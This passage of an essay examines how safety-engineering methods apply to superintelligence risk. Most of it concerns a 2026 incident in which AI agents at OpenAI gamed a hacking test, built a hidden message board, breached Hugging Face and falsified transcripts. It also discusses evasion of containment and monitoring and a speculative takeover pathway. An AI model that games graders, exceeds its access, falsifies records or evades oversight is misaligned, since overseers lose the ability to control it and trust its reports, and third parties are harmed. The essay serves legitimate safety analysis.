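The tree has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. It also contains few new claims about AI, since they took its structure from other writers. It is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two people might both put the overall risk at 1% but disagree about every condition. Some sceptics doubt the first condition, and others reject the fifth because they expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to become cooperative. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence that had gained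 such an advantage, so in his view the sixth condition would hold automatically.

Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it begins to improve itself, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later correction. They could not tell whether one successful measure would be enough or whether developers would need all four, so they joined the measures with an unusual gate labelled "AND/OR?". If each measure independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be about 6% if one success were enough, but about 94% if all four were needed.

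Even Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how failures combine. They write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail, but their next sentence requires both to fail. If each fails independently one time in ten, the chance that containment fails is 19% under the first version and 1% under the second. A reader might never notice the difference in an essay about superintelligence, but anyone who tries to put numbers into the tree has to choose between the two versions.

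The tree has several boxes labelled "other", for kinds of AI or failure that Barrett and Baum had not thought of. Including them is honest, but nobody can say how likely an unknown failure is. Lewis and colleagues had made a similar complaint about reactors, which, unlike advanced AI, already had blueprints.

Barrett and Baum argue that established methods can be used to analyse the risk from superintelligence. They accept that the possible loss of human control is new, but think that analysing the risk is not fundamentally different from analysing other technological disasters, because it still involves people, technologies and sequences of events. They also argue that uncertainty about the probabilities is a reason to estimate them carefully rather than not at all. Baum and others attempted this in 2017 with a model that used expert judgement and, according to the 2021 review by McLean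 and colleagues, recommended formal surveys and a wider range of experts.

This defence works better for the tree's structure than for its arithmetic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers fail to give a superintelligence safe goals and a 10% chance that containment fails. If these are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a superintelligence with unsafe goals would have a reason to escape. If containment failed in 80% of those cases, the chance of both would be 8%.

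In the chemical tank, a residue clogged both valves by accident, whereas a superintelligence could study the second barrier and deliberately look for a way through. Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's suggestions for how it might do so, such as persuading its guards to release it or pretending to malfunction so that they switch off the containment. An analyst can include this in a fault tree as the probability that containment fails given that the AI wants to escape, but failure records for parts such as pumps and valves can't be used to estimate that probability.

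### A refinery engineer's risk matrix

In December 2025, a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil tried a simpler tool, the risk matrix, in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which MIRI published as the author's own view. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood and severity that refinery staff use to decide which dangers to accept and which should stop work. The engineer roughly estimates that the highest risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

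For AI, the engineer took human extinction as the worst credible outcome. No record existed from which to estimate its likelihood, so the engineer used the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. This risk is far too large for an ordinary refinery matrix.

The engineer warns against taking the comparison at face value. The survey figure covers the whole field of AI, whereas refineries judge the annual risk from a single source, and the matrix leaves out AI's benefits. The engineer believes the true likelihood is much higher than 5–10% but does not give the arguments for this. The engineer also concedes that "traditional risk assessment methods mostly fail" for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI.

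The matrix therefore provides no new evidence about how likely extinction is, but it does show how unusual the risk would be if the experts were even roughly right. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would leave the project if the chance of setting the atmosphere on fire was more than 3 in a million. The experts' estimate of 5% is about 17,000 times higher. Even if that estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still exceed Compton's limit, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the probabilities are only opinions.

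The engineer explains that refinery staff count an exploding reactor as a credible scenario, but not a meteor hitting the plant. Sceptics will not accept the engineer's assessment because they think extinction by superintelligence belongs with the meteor. The engineer treats it as credible because many people acknowledge the possibility, but the matrix cannot settle the dispute.

The engineer also estimates how much risk would remain after various precautions. An international ban on superintelligence might make extinction 10 to 100 times less likely, and a massive investment in alignment research might reduce the risk by another factor of 10. The engineer says these factors are guesses. The refinery equivalent is a budget plan that shows managers how much safety their money buys. The same essay observes that no major AI company appears to have published an estimate of the risk that would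 remain after its own precautions.

The essay's most useful idea may be a distinction that requires no probabilities. Reliability engineers distinguish *evident* failures, which people notice during normal use, from *hidden* ones, which they discover only in an emergency. A flat spare tyre, for example, is hidden until somebody needs it. Developers sometimes test an AI by giving it a tempting opportunity to deceive them. If they then train it to pass such tests, it may learn to behave honestly, or it may learn to recognise the tests and conceal its deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

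### STPA and PRA at the AI frontier

By 2025 companies were building and using highly capable models, though not superintelligence, so engineers had some real systems to assess. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), all the leading companies had published plans for managing the risks, but none described in detail a structured way of finding hazards.

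Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for *AI control*, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. He listed unsafe control actions and found that STPA could identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. He recommended using STPA alongside companies' existing tests and emergency procedures.

He took the scenario and the threat from the existing sketch, so the analysis could show how people and software might fail to stop the AI, but not whether it would turn against its developers. In a hypothetical example, a security team lets an AI agent keep working after a warning because the same alarm has gone off falsely 50 times that week, a problem the team can fix without knowing the AI's goals.

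Studying the organization around an AI may be the most promising way to apply safety engineering to a machine that does not yet exist. Nobody can describe the internal design of a superintelligence, but the company that might build one already has managers, security teams and rules about who can switch things off, all of which analysts can study now. A sufficiently capable AI might still defeat these controls, so the analysis can remove obvious weaknesses but cannot show that the remaining controls are strong enough.

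*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, returns to numerical estimates. Assessors work through the ways an AI system could harm society, assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool then combines the results into a report card with overall estimates.

If the assessors have no failure data, their likelihood bands are opinions, like the figures in the MIRI essay. But someone who disagrees with a written assumption can change it and see how the result changes. The greater danger is that the overall estimate may look more reliable than the judgements behind it, as happened with the summary of Rasmussen's reactor study.

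These tools have not yet filled the gap that Barrett and Baum tried to fill. Nine years after their fault tree, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still described warnings of human extinction as mostly vague and found few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could threaten humanity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of a workshop, says researchers have turned abstract fears about catastrophe into more structured accounts. But it says these accounts are hard to use for practical decisions, such as which safeguards to pay for first or how much risk to allow.

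### How a safety case for AI can go wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they have decades of experience with critical systems such as flight controls. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) says that efforts to justify confidence in AI could go wrong if people address the wrong risks, use techniques that are too weak, or fail to explain their claims to the public.

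Some argue that aviation engineers are very good at checking that a system meets its safety requirements, and that no modern aircraft has crashed because that check failed. In their view, accidents happen because the requirements were wrong or incomplete. They cite the 737 MAX, whose makers had not properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

This is close to what early AI risk researchers feared. Safety engineers had plenty of experience with the general problem, but none of their machines could resist correction.

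AI is hard to assess because nobody understands a trained model well enough to check its behaviour in every circumstance. People can also use a general-purpose model almost anywhere, so its makers cannot list the hazards of its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to analyse some representative uses in detail. They also accept that the traditional process is difficult to apply to existential threats.

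They disagree with many AI risk researchers about which risks matter. They think governments and companies have concentrated on extreme scenarios without explaining how they chose them. Fairly good AI could also do great damage, for example by putting people out of work or flooding the world with mediocre information. A small harm can become intolerable when millions of people suffer it.

Their second worry, that techniques are weak, applies directly to dangerous AI. Companies rely on methods such as *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say such tests provide very low confidence. When companies find a problem, they often adjust the model itself, which the two compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

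Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to surround the model with other safeguards. One is a *guard*, a simpler program that checks the model's actions and that engineers can verify much more thoroughly. This works where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A guard could easily check that a chemical plant's temperature stays below a limit, regardless of the AI's reasoning. A guard that recognises every harmful plan a superintelligence might devise would be much harder to write. Engineers can also use a second, independently developed system to check the first. Bloomfield and Rushby think this probably makes the whole system safer, but they warn that engineers can't assume the two will fail independently.

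They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in writing safety cases. They propose attaching doubts to particular claims and requiring the writers of the case to refute each doubt or openly accept the remaining risk. They also want people to write *counter-cases*, which argue that the system is unsafe. Writing a counter-case for the Nimrod might have revealed its fire hazards.

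They also ask whether evidence would support the opposite claim equally well. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is dangerous. A safe AI would pass their test 99% of the time, and a dangerous AI that recognised the test would pass 95% of the time. If the AI passes, the developers should lower their estimate only to about 9.6%. If a dangerous AI could not recognise the test and would pass only 10% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate to about 1.1%. Developers therefore need some idea of how often a dangerous AI would pass a test before they cite a pass in a safety case.

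## Whether today's AI incidents say anything about superintelligence

Early AI risk researchers had no incidents to study, but by 2026 there were some. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into another company's computers during a test at OpenAI. Investigators could later read transcripts of the agents' actions. People who fear superintelligence have long argued that no number of such incidents can show whether a far more capable system is safe, because no one could recover from that system's first serious failure.

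### No second attempt

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI that is able to overpower humanity and has the wrong goals could kill everyone or take control permanently.
2. Nobody could then study the failure and try again.
3. All earlier experience therefore comes from systems that were unable to overpower people.
4. Those systems differ from the first one that can, in ways that affect whether it is safe.
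5. So experience with them cannot show that the first one that can will be safe.

Bostrom made the second point in his 2002 paper on existential risks. Yudkowsky speaks of the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that a badly aligned one would kill everybody. He doesn't think aligning such an AI is impossible in principle, and he expects people would find out within a century which ideas worked if they had unlimited retries.

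In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, say the difficulty lies in the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to overpower people, and "after", when it is strong enough. They compare it to launching a space probe. Engineers can test one on the ground for years, but they can't go and repair it after launch, and a test chamber never quite reproduces the conditions in space. Space agencies lost many probes while learning to build reliable ones, but they could try again after each loss.

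The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Engineers often learn about dangerous things from harmless versions of them. For example, they can test a model aircraft in a wind tunnel to find out whether the wing will stall. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker AI systems, but he thinks some of that information will be wrong or missing where it matters most. He needs a reason to expect this of AI when it is not true of wings.

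### Good behaviour from a weak or watched system

Suppose a shop owner watches a new cashier on camera for 300 shifts, and no money goes missing. By the rule of three, the chance of a theft on any one shift is probably below 1%, but only for shifts with the camera on. An honest cashier and a thief waiting for the camera to be off would both have produced this record, so the owner has learned very little about what the cashier will do without the camera.

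An AI with bad goals might behave well for similar reasons. If it is weak, acting against its developers would fail. If they are watching, they would catch it and retrain it. The first reason disappears once the system is strong enough, and the second once it finds itself unobserved. The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every trial, but here it would rise when a failure could do the most harm.

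Only an AI that understands its situation and can plan around it could fake good behaviour. A much simpler system's record would reflect its real behaviour, but that record would be a poor guide to a system that can plan.

*Transfer* means that evidence gathered on one system holds for a different or more capable one. Let *t* be the probability that it does. A rough estimate of the new system's risk is then

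risk = *t* × (risk shown by the tests) + (1 − *t*) × (risk assumed without them)

Suppose weaker systems have passed 10,000 trials without a failure, and an analyst concludes from these tests that the risk is no more than 0.03%. Without any tests, the analyst would have estimated 10%. If the analyst is 90% confident that the evidence transfers to superintelligence, the combined estimate is about 1.03%. A million clean trials would lower it only to about 1.00%. The formula has the same structure as the one Ord and colleagues used for flawed safety arguments, and it has a similar consequence. After a certain point, more testing of weak systems barely lowers the estimate, and only better reasons to believe in transfer can reduce it much.

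Yudkowsky also expects some problems to appear only at high levels of ability, such as an AI deliberately looking better aligned than it is. If people know nothing else about the order in which problems will appear, he suggests guessing that this one comes around the middle, with about half of the problems appearing after it. That guess is based on ignorance and has the same weakness as giving an untested machine a 50% chance of failing.

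The cashier example gives much more reason to doubt good records than bad ones. A cashier who steals in full view of a camera would very likely steal without one. Similarly, an AI that cheats while its developers can read its reasoning shows that their training can produce an AI that cheats. If they retrain it and the cheating stops, its record is again hard to trust, because the retraining may only have hidden the problem.

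### Small steps and shared causes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that people have to get the first critical try right but rejected the claim that they cannot learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that researchers can build small versions of the feared problems and see which remedies work.

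Christiano has also long expected AI to improve fairly smoothly. In 2018 he defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In that case, people would live with very capable AI for some time before anyone built a superintelligence. The last system that couldn't overpower humanity would closely resemble the first that could, as one version of an airliner resembles the next, so *t* would be high.

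An AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities grew smoothly. Imagine six versions of an AI whose chances of successfully seizing control are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and suppose that each would try only if its chance were above 50%. The first five would behave perfectly, but the sixth would try to seize control despite being only slightly more capable than the fifth.

For this to happen, all the earlier versions must judge their chances well and be willing to wait. If 1,000 copies of an early version each had an independent 1% chance of acting too soon, the chance that none of them would is about 1 in 23,000. Copies of one model are not independent, so the true chance that none would act too soon would be higher, but this is still a good reason to expect some clumsy early attempts.

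Failures at different levels of ability may also share a cause, as the near misses around Washington shared one with the later collision. A training method that rewards cheating may do so whether the AI is mediocre or brilliant. An investigator who traces an incident to the training method learns something about every system trained that way, and can look for the same cause in the next one before it fails.

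Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject attempts to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a young driver's risk from the records of other young drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that extinction by AI has no reference class and that there is no theory from which to calculate its probability. They consider the published estimates too unreliable to guide governments, and those estimates would include the survey answers in the MIRI engineer's risk matrix.

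In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from AI, whatever form it takes. This is close to Wildavsky's position and open to Goodin's objection that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by doubting the first step of the argument. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, and think people can control how much power it gets. But if there is no reference class, nobody can use one to show that the risk is low either. Whether people can withhold power from a capable AI depends partly on security and management, and the events at OpenAI provide some evidence on this.

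### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was an internal research model that it never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

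The ExploitGym test gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found one another through a shared internal service and turned it into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face and reached private databases and code.

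The agents had started by looking for ways to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Within hours they had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it the wrong way. So they set out to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

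Some agents risked ruining their own chances of success to learn something useful to the rest. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. It sent some of them to recruit agents with little time left, and those recruits then ran experiments that were likely to make them fail.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's technical report shows that the behaviour had started well before July. On 12 May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note for any other agent that might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and began to add their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

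On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. Investigators then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board.

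The incident managers had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. They had treated the July outage as a software problem. The repairs dealt with that problem, but the next agents still had impossible tasks and the same habits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an admission that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

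Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, after another alarm.

Controllers near Washington waited almost twelve years for somebody to act on their proposal. Agents at OpenAI took only about two months to go from leaving their first note to breaching another company, so an organisation that takes three months to review its near misses would have been too late to prevent the breach.

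### What the investigators could see

OpenAI investigated the breach itself and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited in two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's resulting report at 37 pages and the outsiders' at 91.

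In some respects the outside investigators had better evidence than an air crash leaves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning before each action, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated from it that they had more than 90% of the relevant activity. They could read an agent's reasoning for joining the attack, while the Washington investigators could only infer why a pilot had mistaken one set of lights for another.

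But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. After the first two visits they had seen about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied most of the rest for the third. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalls that on the second-to-last day they discovered that the agents had tried to manipulate their own transcripts. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they might have missed this finding, which was one of their most important.

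They could not read so much text themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, did this work. They found it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases found were small and obvious tests, and better-hidden ones could not be ruled out. Flight recorders can be damaged or lost, but crash investigators do not have to consider whether the aircraft itself falsified the data.

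The outsiders and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones that METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI set the dates they would cover, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without their saying so. They did not examine:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
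- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs were any good

These questions matter most for whether lessons from today's incidents transfer to superintelligence. METR's earlier proposal included most of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and that METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

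The two reports also differ on the agents' motives and on falsified records. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents wanted to understand the scorer. Developers can hide the answers better if the agents wanted answers, but that would not solve the problem if the agents wanted to deceive whoever marked their work. OpenAI also reports that no attempt it observed to falsify a record of actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified transcripts, unless the two groups were looking at different logs.

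### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew agents away from their own work. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they had to work.

The company then looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Their unauthorised messages did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not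 have, increased sharply.

A shared cause like this would make an incident informative about later systems. OpenAI found this one in hindsight by searching old records with its own tools, and nobody outside the company has published a check of that work.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, which might have prevented the breach. The Washington investigators made a similar calculation about cockpit alerts, but they considered equipment that already existed, while OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after learning what to look for.

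### Who has to report an AI incident

Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, observed in its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that people had learned of recent AI incidents only through independent research and announcements by companies and government testers. Several jurisdictions already required reports, so GovAI asked why those requirements had not done more.

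California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report under state law. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
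- require independent investigations of serious cases
- make it easier to identify which agent did something
- specify what data developers must keep
- try out legal protection for developers who report early and candidly
- check that developers carry out repairs and share the lessons

The second recommendation matters especially for superintelligence because a rule that covers only products on the market would not apply to a dangerous system that its developer was still testing. The model behind most of the July attack was never for sale.

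Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts has introduced a bill to create a body closer to the NTSB. ExecutiveGov describes a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings. Like the NTSB, it would have no regulatory power, and it would run a voluntary, anonymous scheme for reporting near misses. A board with these powers could have chosen its questions without OpenAI's agreement and stayed for longer than six days. Congress would still have to pass the bill, and because it is about cybersecurity, it might not cover an AI that deceived its developers without breaching anybody's systems.

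The industry has proposed its own scheme. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments in August on a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would look for common causes and publish advice. Contributors to the draft included Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. They would also have to warn customers within 72 hours if there were credible signs that data had leaked.

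NASA's scheme relies on protecting pilots who report honest mistakes, and a pilot writing in CircleID's *SAFE for Whom* calls this bargain the heart of the system. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE has no such formal protection. Its supporters hope companies will take part anyway, because security experts are already used to sharing information about threats.

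An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent, which records everything the agent does, is like a flight recorder. The comparison combines NASA's voluntary reports with the recorders that the NTSB examines after a crash. AI developers may need both, because a company can decline to describe an embarrassing failure and an agent can falsify a transcript. Keeping a second record on a machine the agent cannot reach would help with falsified transcripts.

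The Open Secure AI Alliance, the group behind SAFE, has more than 100 members, and the Linux Foundation now runs it. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not members, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). This is like an aviation scheme without Boeing and Airbus, which could still learn a lot from airlines but little about aircraft still in development.

Even a scheme with full membership would have trouble deciding what to collect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that models can develop unexpected abilities and cause kinds of incidents nobody had listed. In May 2026, a form for AI incidents would probably not have had a box for agents leaving notes for one another, whereas an airline's form can have one for altitude errors because they are a known problem.

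### What carries over to a more capable system

Lessons from organisational failures are the easiest to apply to superintelligence, because these failures do not depend on what the AI is trying to do. The staff who let the June test continue would have faced much the same decision with a more dangerous model. OpenAI has since made pausing the default. If its monitors raise a severe alarm, the teams on call are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This should help with any system whose misbehaviour sets off an alarm, but a far more capable system might avoid setting one off.

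Containment failures are also evidence about superintelligence, because a barrier that failed against the models of 2026 will not hold a far more capable system. A barrier that held against those models would be much weaker evidence that it could hold a superintelligence. OpenAI now plans several independent layers of protection, as engineers do when valves might clog together. The agents in July spent days looking for anything their obstacles had in common, and a superintelligence would presumably look harder.

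The events of May and June were useful as near misses because they shared a cause with the breach. If developers don't report such events, other companies cannot check whether their own agents do the same. The same would apply to a superintelligence in training, provided that it misbehaved in small ways first.

To get a passing score, the agents acquired access, recruited help and tried to hide what they had done. This gives some support to the old prediction that a machine will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. To conclude that a superintelligence would seek power over humanity, one must also assume that its training would produce similar tendencies and that developers would not have removed them by then.

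There is evidence against that assumption as well as for it. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to fool people rather than automated graders. In early experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that its customers use. That suggests much of the behaviour depended on the setting. It could also mean that the instructions only suppress the tendency, in which case the behaviour will return if somebody removes them, as OpenAI did for the test.

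Cotra takes a much darker view, which she stresses is her own. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or reading a file it shouldn't have. Compared with those cases, the July attack feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. She thinks they might then recruit later models and disable the monitoring. After that, they could gain control of the company as it handed over more of its work, and then seize power from governments that had come to depend on AI.

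An analyst could try to score this as the NRC scores a broken generator. If each of these four stages had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last would be 1 in 16. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 1 in 10,000. Nobody has records for any of these stages, so Cotra's "more than halfway" is better read as an expression of alarm than as a measurement. Her six-month forecast is more useful, because testers can check by early 2027 whether agents have the abilities she expects. The speed of change she describes is also a reason not to rely on small steps, since developers may have only months to learn from one system before they train the next.

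Cotra doubts there will be another warning this clear. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and wrote openly about it in their reasoning, so people could find out what they had done. Agents that tried to fool investigators might leave less evidence. If reported incidents become rarer after 2026, the repairs may have worked, or the agents may have become better at hiding what they do. To tell which explanation is right, investigators will need records that the agents could not have altered.

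## Who from safety engineering took part in early AI risk work

Few people trained in safety engineering worked on the risk from superintelligence before 2016, but the two fields had some contact. AI researchers borrowed the term "safety engineering" and later the word "accident". MIRI also interviewed several people who had spent their careers on software whose failure could kill someone.

### A new field with a borrowed name

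In August 2012 the philosophy journal Topoi published *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote it with Joshua Fox, a research associate at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). They complained that most researchers in machine ethics were arguing about which ethical theory to program into machines no cleverer than people.

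They wanted engineers to design safety mechanisms that would still work after an AI had redesigned itself thousands of times. They expected a superintelligence to get around any rule people imposed on it, so it would need cooperative goals from the start. Ideally, each version would prove mathematically that the next was safe. They admitted this might be impossible, partly because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.

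As a stopgap, they suggested keeping the AI on an isolated computer and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two equally promising possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, could ask the AI which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but the AI could not have hidden anything harmful in a cure that a human had designed.

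Safety engineers also use barriers and independent reviewers, but Yampolskiy and Fox took their examples of oversight from medicine and biology. They cited the review boards that approve experiments on people, and the rules biologists drew up for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference. Their list of about 90 references includes an Isaac Asimov story and the Unabomber's manifesto, but nothing on accident investigation or hazard analysis. They wrote that the new field needed decision theorists, neuroscientists, computer scientists and "other specialists", but did not list safety engineers. They were writing for philosophers, which may explain some of these choices.

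### MIRI's interviews

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, tried more directly to learn from people who build safety-critical systems. By its own count, MIRI published 54 expert interviews in 2014, nearly all of which he and his colleagues had begun in 2013 or early 2014 (MIRI, 2015). The interviews covered many subjects, including physics and AI, but at least eight of the people MIRI interviewed in this period worked on making software safe, secure or provably correct.

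Kathleen Fisher, one of MIRI's interviewees, ran a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build computer-controlled physical systems with mathematically proven safety and security properties. Johann Schumann, interviewed in MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), worked at a NASA research centre on verifying air traffic control algorithms and software that adapts as it runs. Many of the interviewees were computer scientists who proved properties of programs, so their work was closer to MIRI's mathematics than an accident investigator's would have been.

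In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), Muehlhauser described "two cultures" of system safety. Developers in the first build a system that works and try to make it safe near the end. Those in the second think strong guarantees are generally possible only if they design for safety from the beginning. Most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to belonged to the first culture, while Fisher and others who worked on safety-critical systems belonged to the second.

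In mid-2014 MIRI made the interviews a lower priority because of "apparent diminishing returns" and focused on technical research and recruitment. At least one interviewee joined its staff: Benja Fallenstein, who had studied mathematical models of human and animal behaviour, became a research fellow in April 2014.

### A road traffic engineer on uncertainty

John Ridgway had worked on road traffic systems for 28 years and had recently retired when Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI. His projects included the safety case for a computer system that controls traffic on the M42, an English motorway. Muehlhauser asked Ridgway about his expertise, how he became interested in philosophy and psychology, and whether his colleagues shared that interest. He also asked how these subjects would help engineers, what ethical problems arise when people pass risks to one another, and what Ridgway would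 change about the industry, but he did not ask about AI.

Ridgway's interest began with project planning. His department used to estimate how long each task would take and calculate a project's end date from these estimates. A colleague suggested giving each task a likely, minimum and maximum duration, then running many random simulations to produce a range of possible end dates. Ridgway, who had trained as a physicist, knew that this method worked well for particles, whose behaviour varies at random. But the range for a software task came from the planners' ignorance, and nobody could justify the shape of the probability curve. The planners were also about as unsure of the minimum and maximum as of the likely duration. He concluded that the simulation would add no real information.

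When Ridgway moved into safety engineering, he found the same problem in elaborate fault trees filled with probabilities from "expert" opinion. He thought engineers were confusing *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance (the roll of a fair die), with *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge (the roll of a die that may be loaded). Statistics on failed components can help with aleatoric uncertainty, but Ridgway thought epistemic uncertainty increasingly dominated his profession, especially with complex software, adaptive systems and anything that interacts with its surroundings in new ways. He recommended methods designed for epistemic uncertainty, such as Bayesian ones, and basic training in the biases that distort judgements of likelihood.

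His colleagues were not interested. His employer's training department was called "The Best Practice Centre", which implied that anything he said that differed from its courses was not best practice. He wrote articles for the newsletter of the Safety Critical Systems Club instead.

Ridgway also described a conflict between two rules. British law requires organisations to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a further principle holds that a change to a system should not increase the overall risk. The two are usually compatible if one organisation owns all the risks, but may conflict if several do. For example, a motorway operator might close a dangerous slip road, sending traffic past a school on a road that the local council manages. The operator would have reduced its own risk by increasing the council's. Ridgway thought engineers needed ethical rules for such cases, such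 as never transferring a risk to people without their knowledge and consent. He wanted the law to require people in key safety roles to join a professional body, modelled partly on the legal profession.

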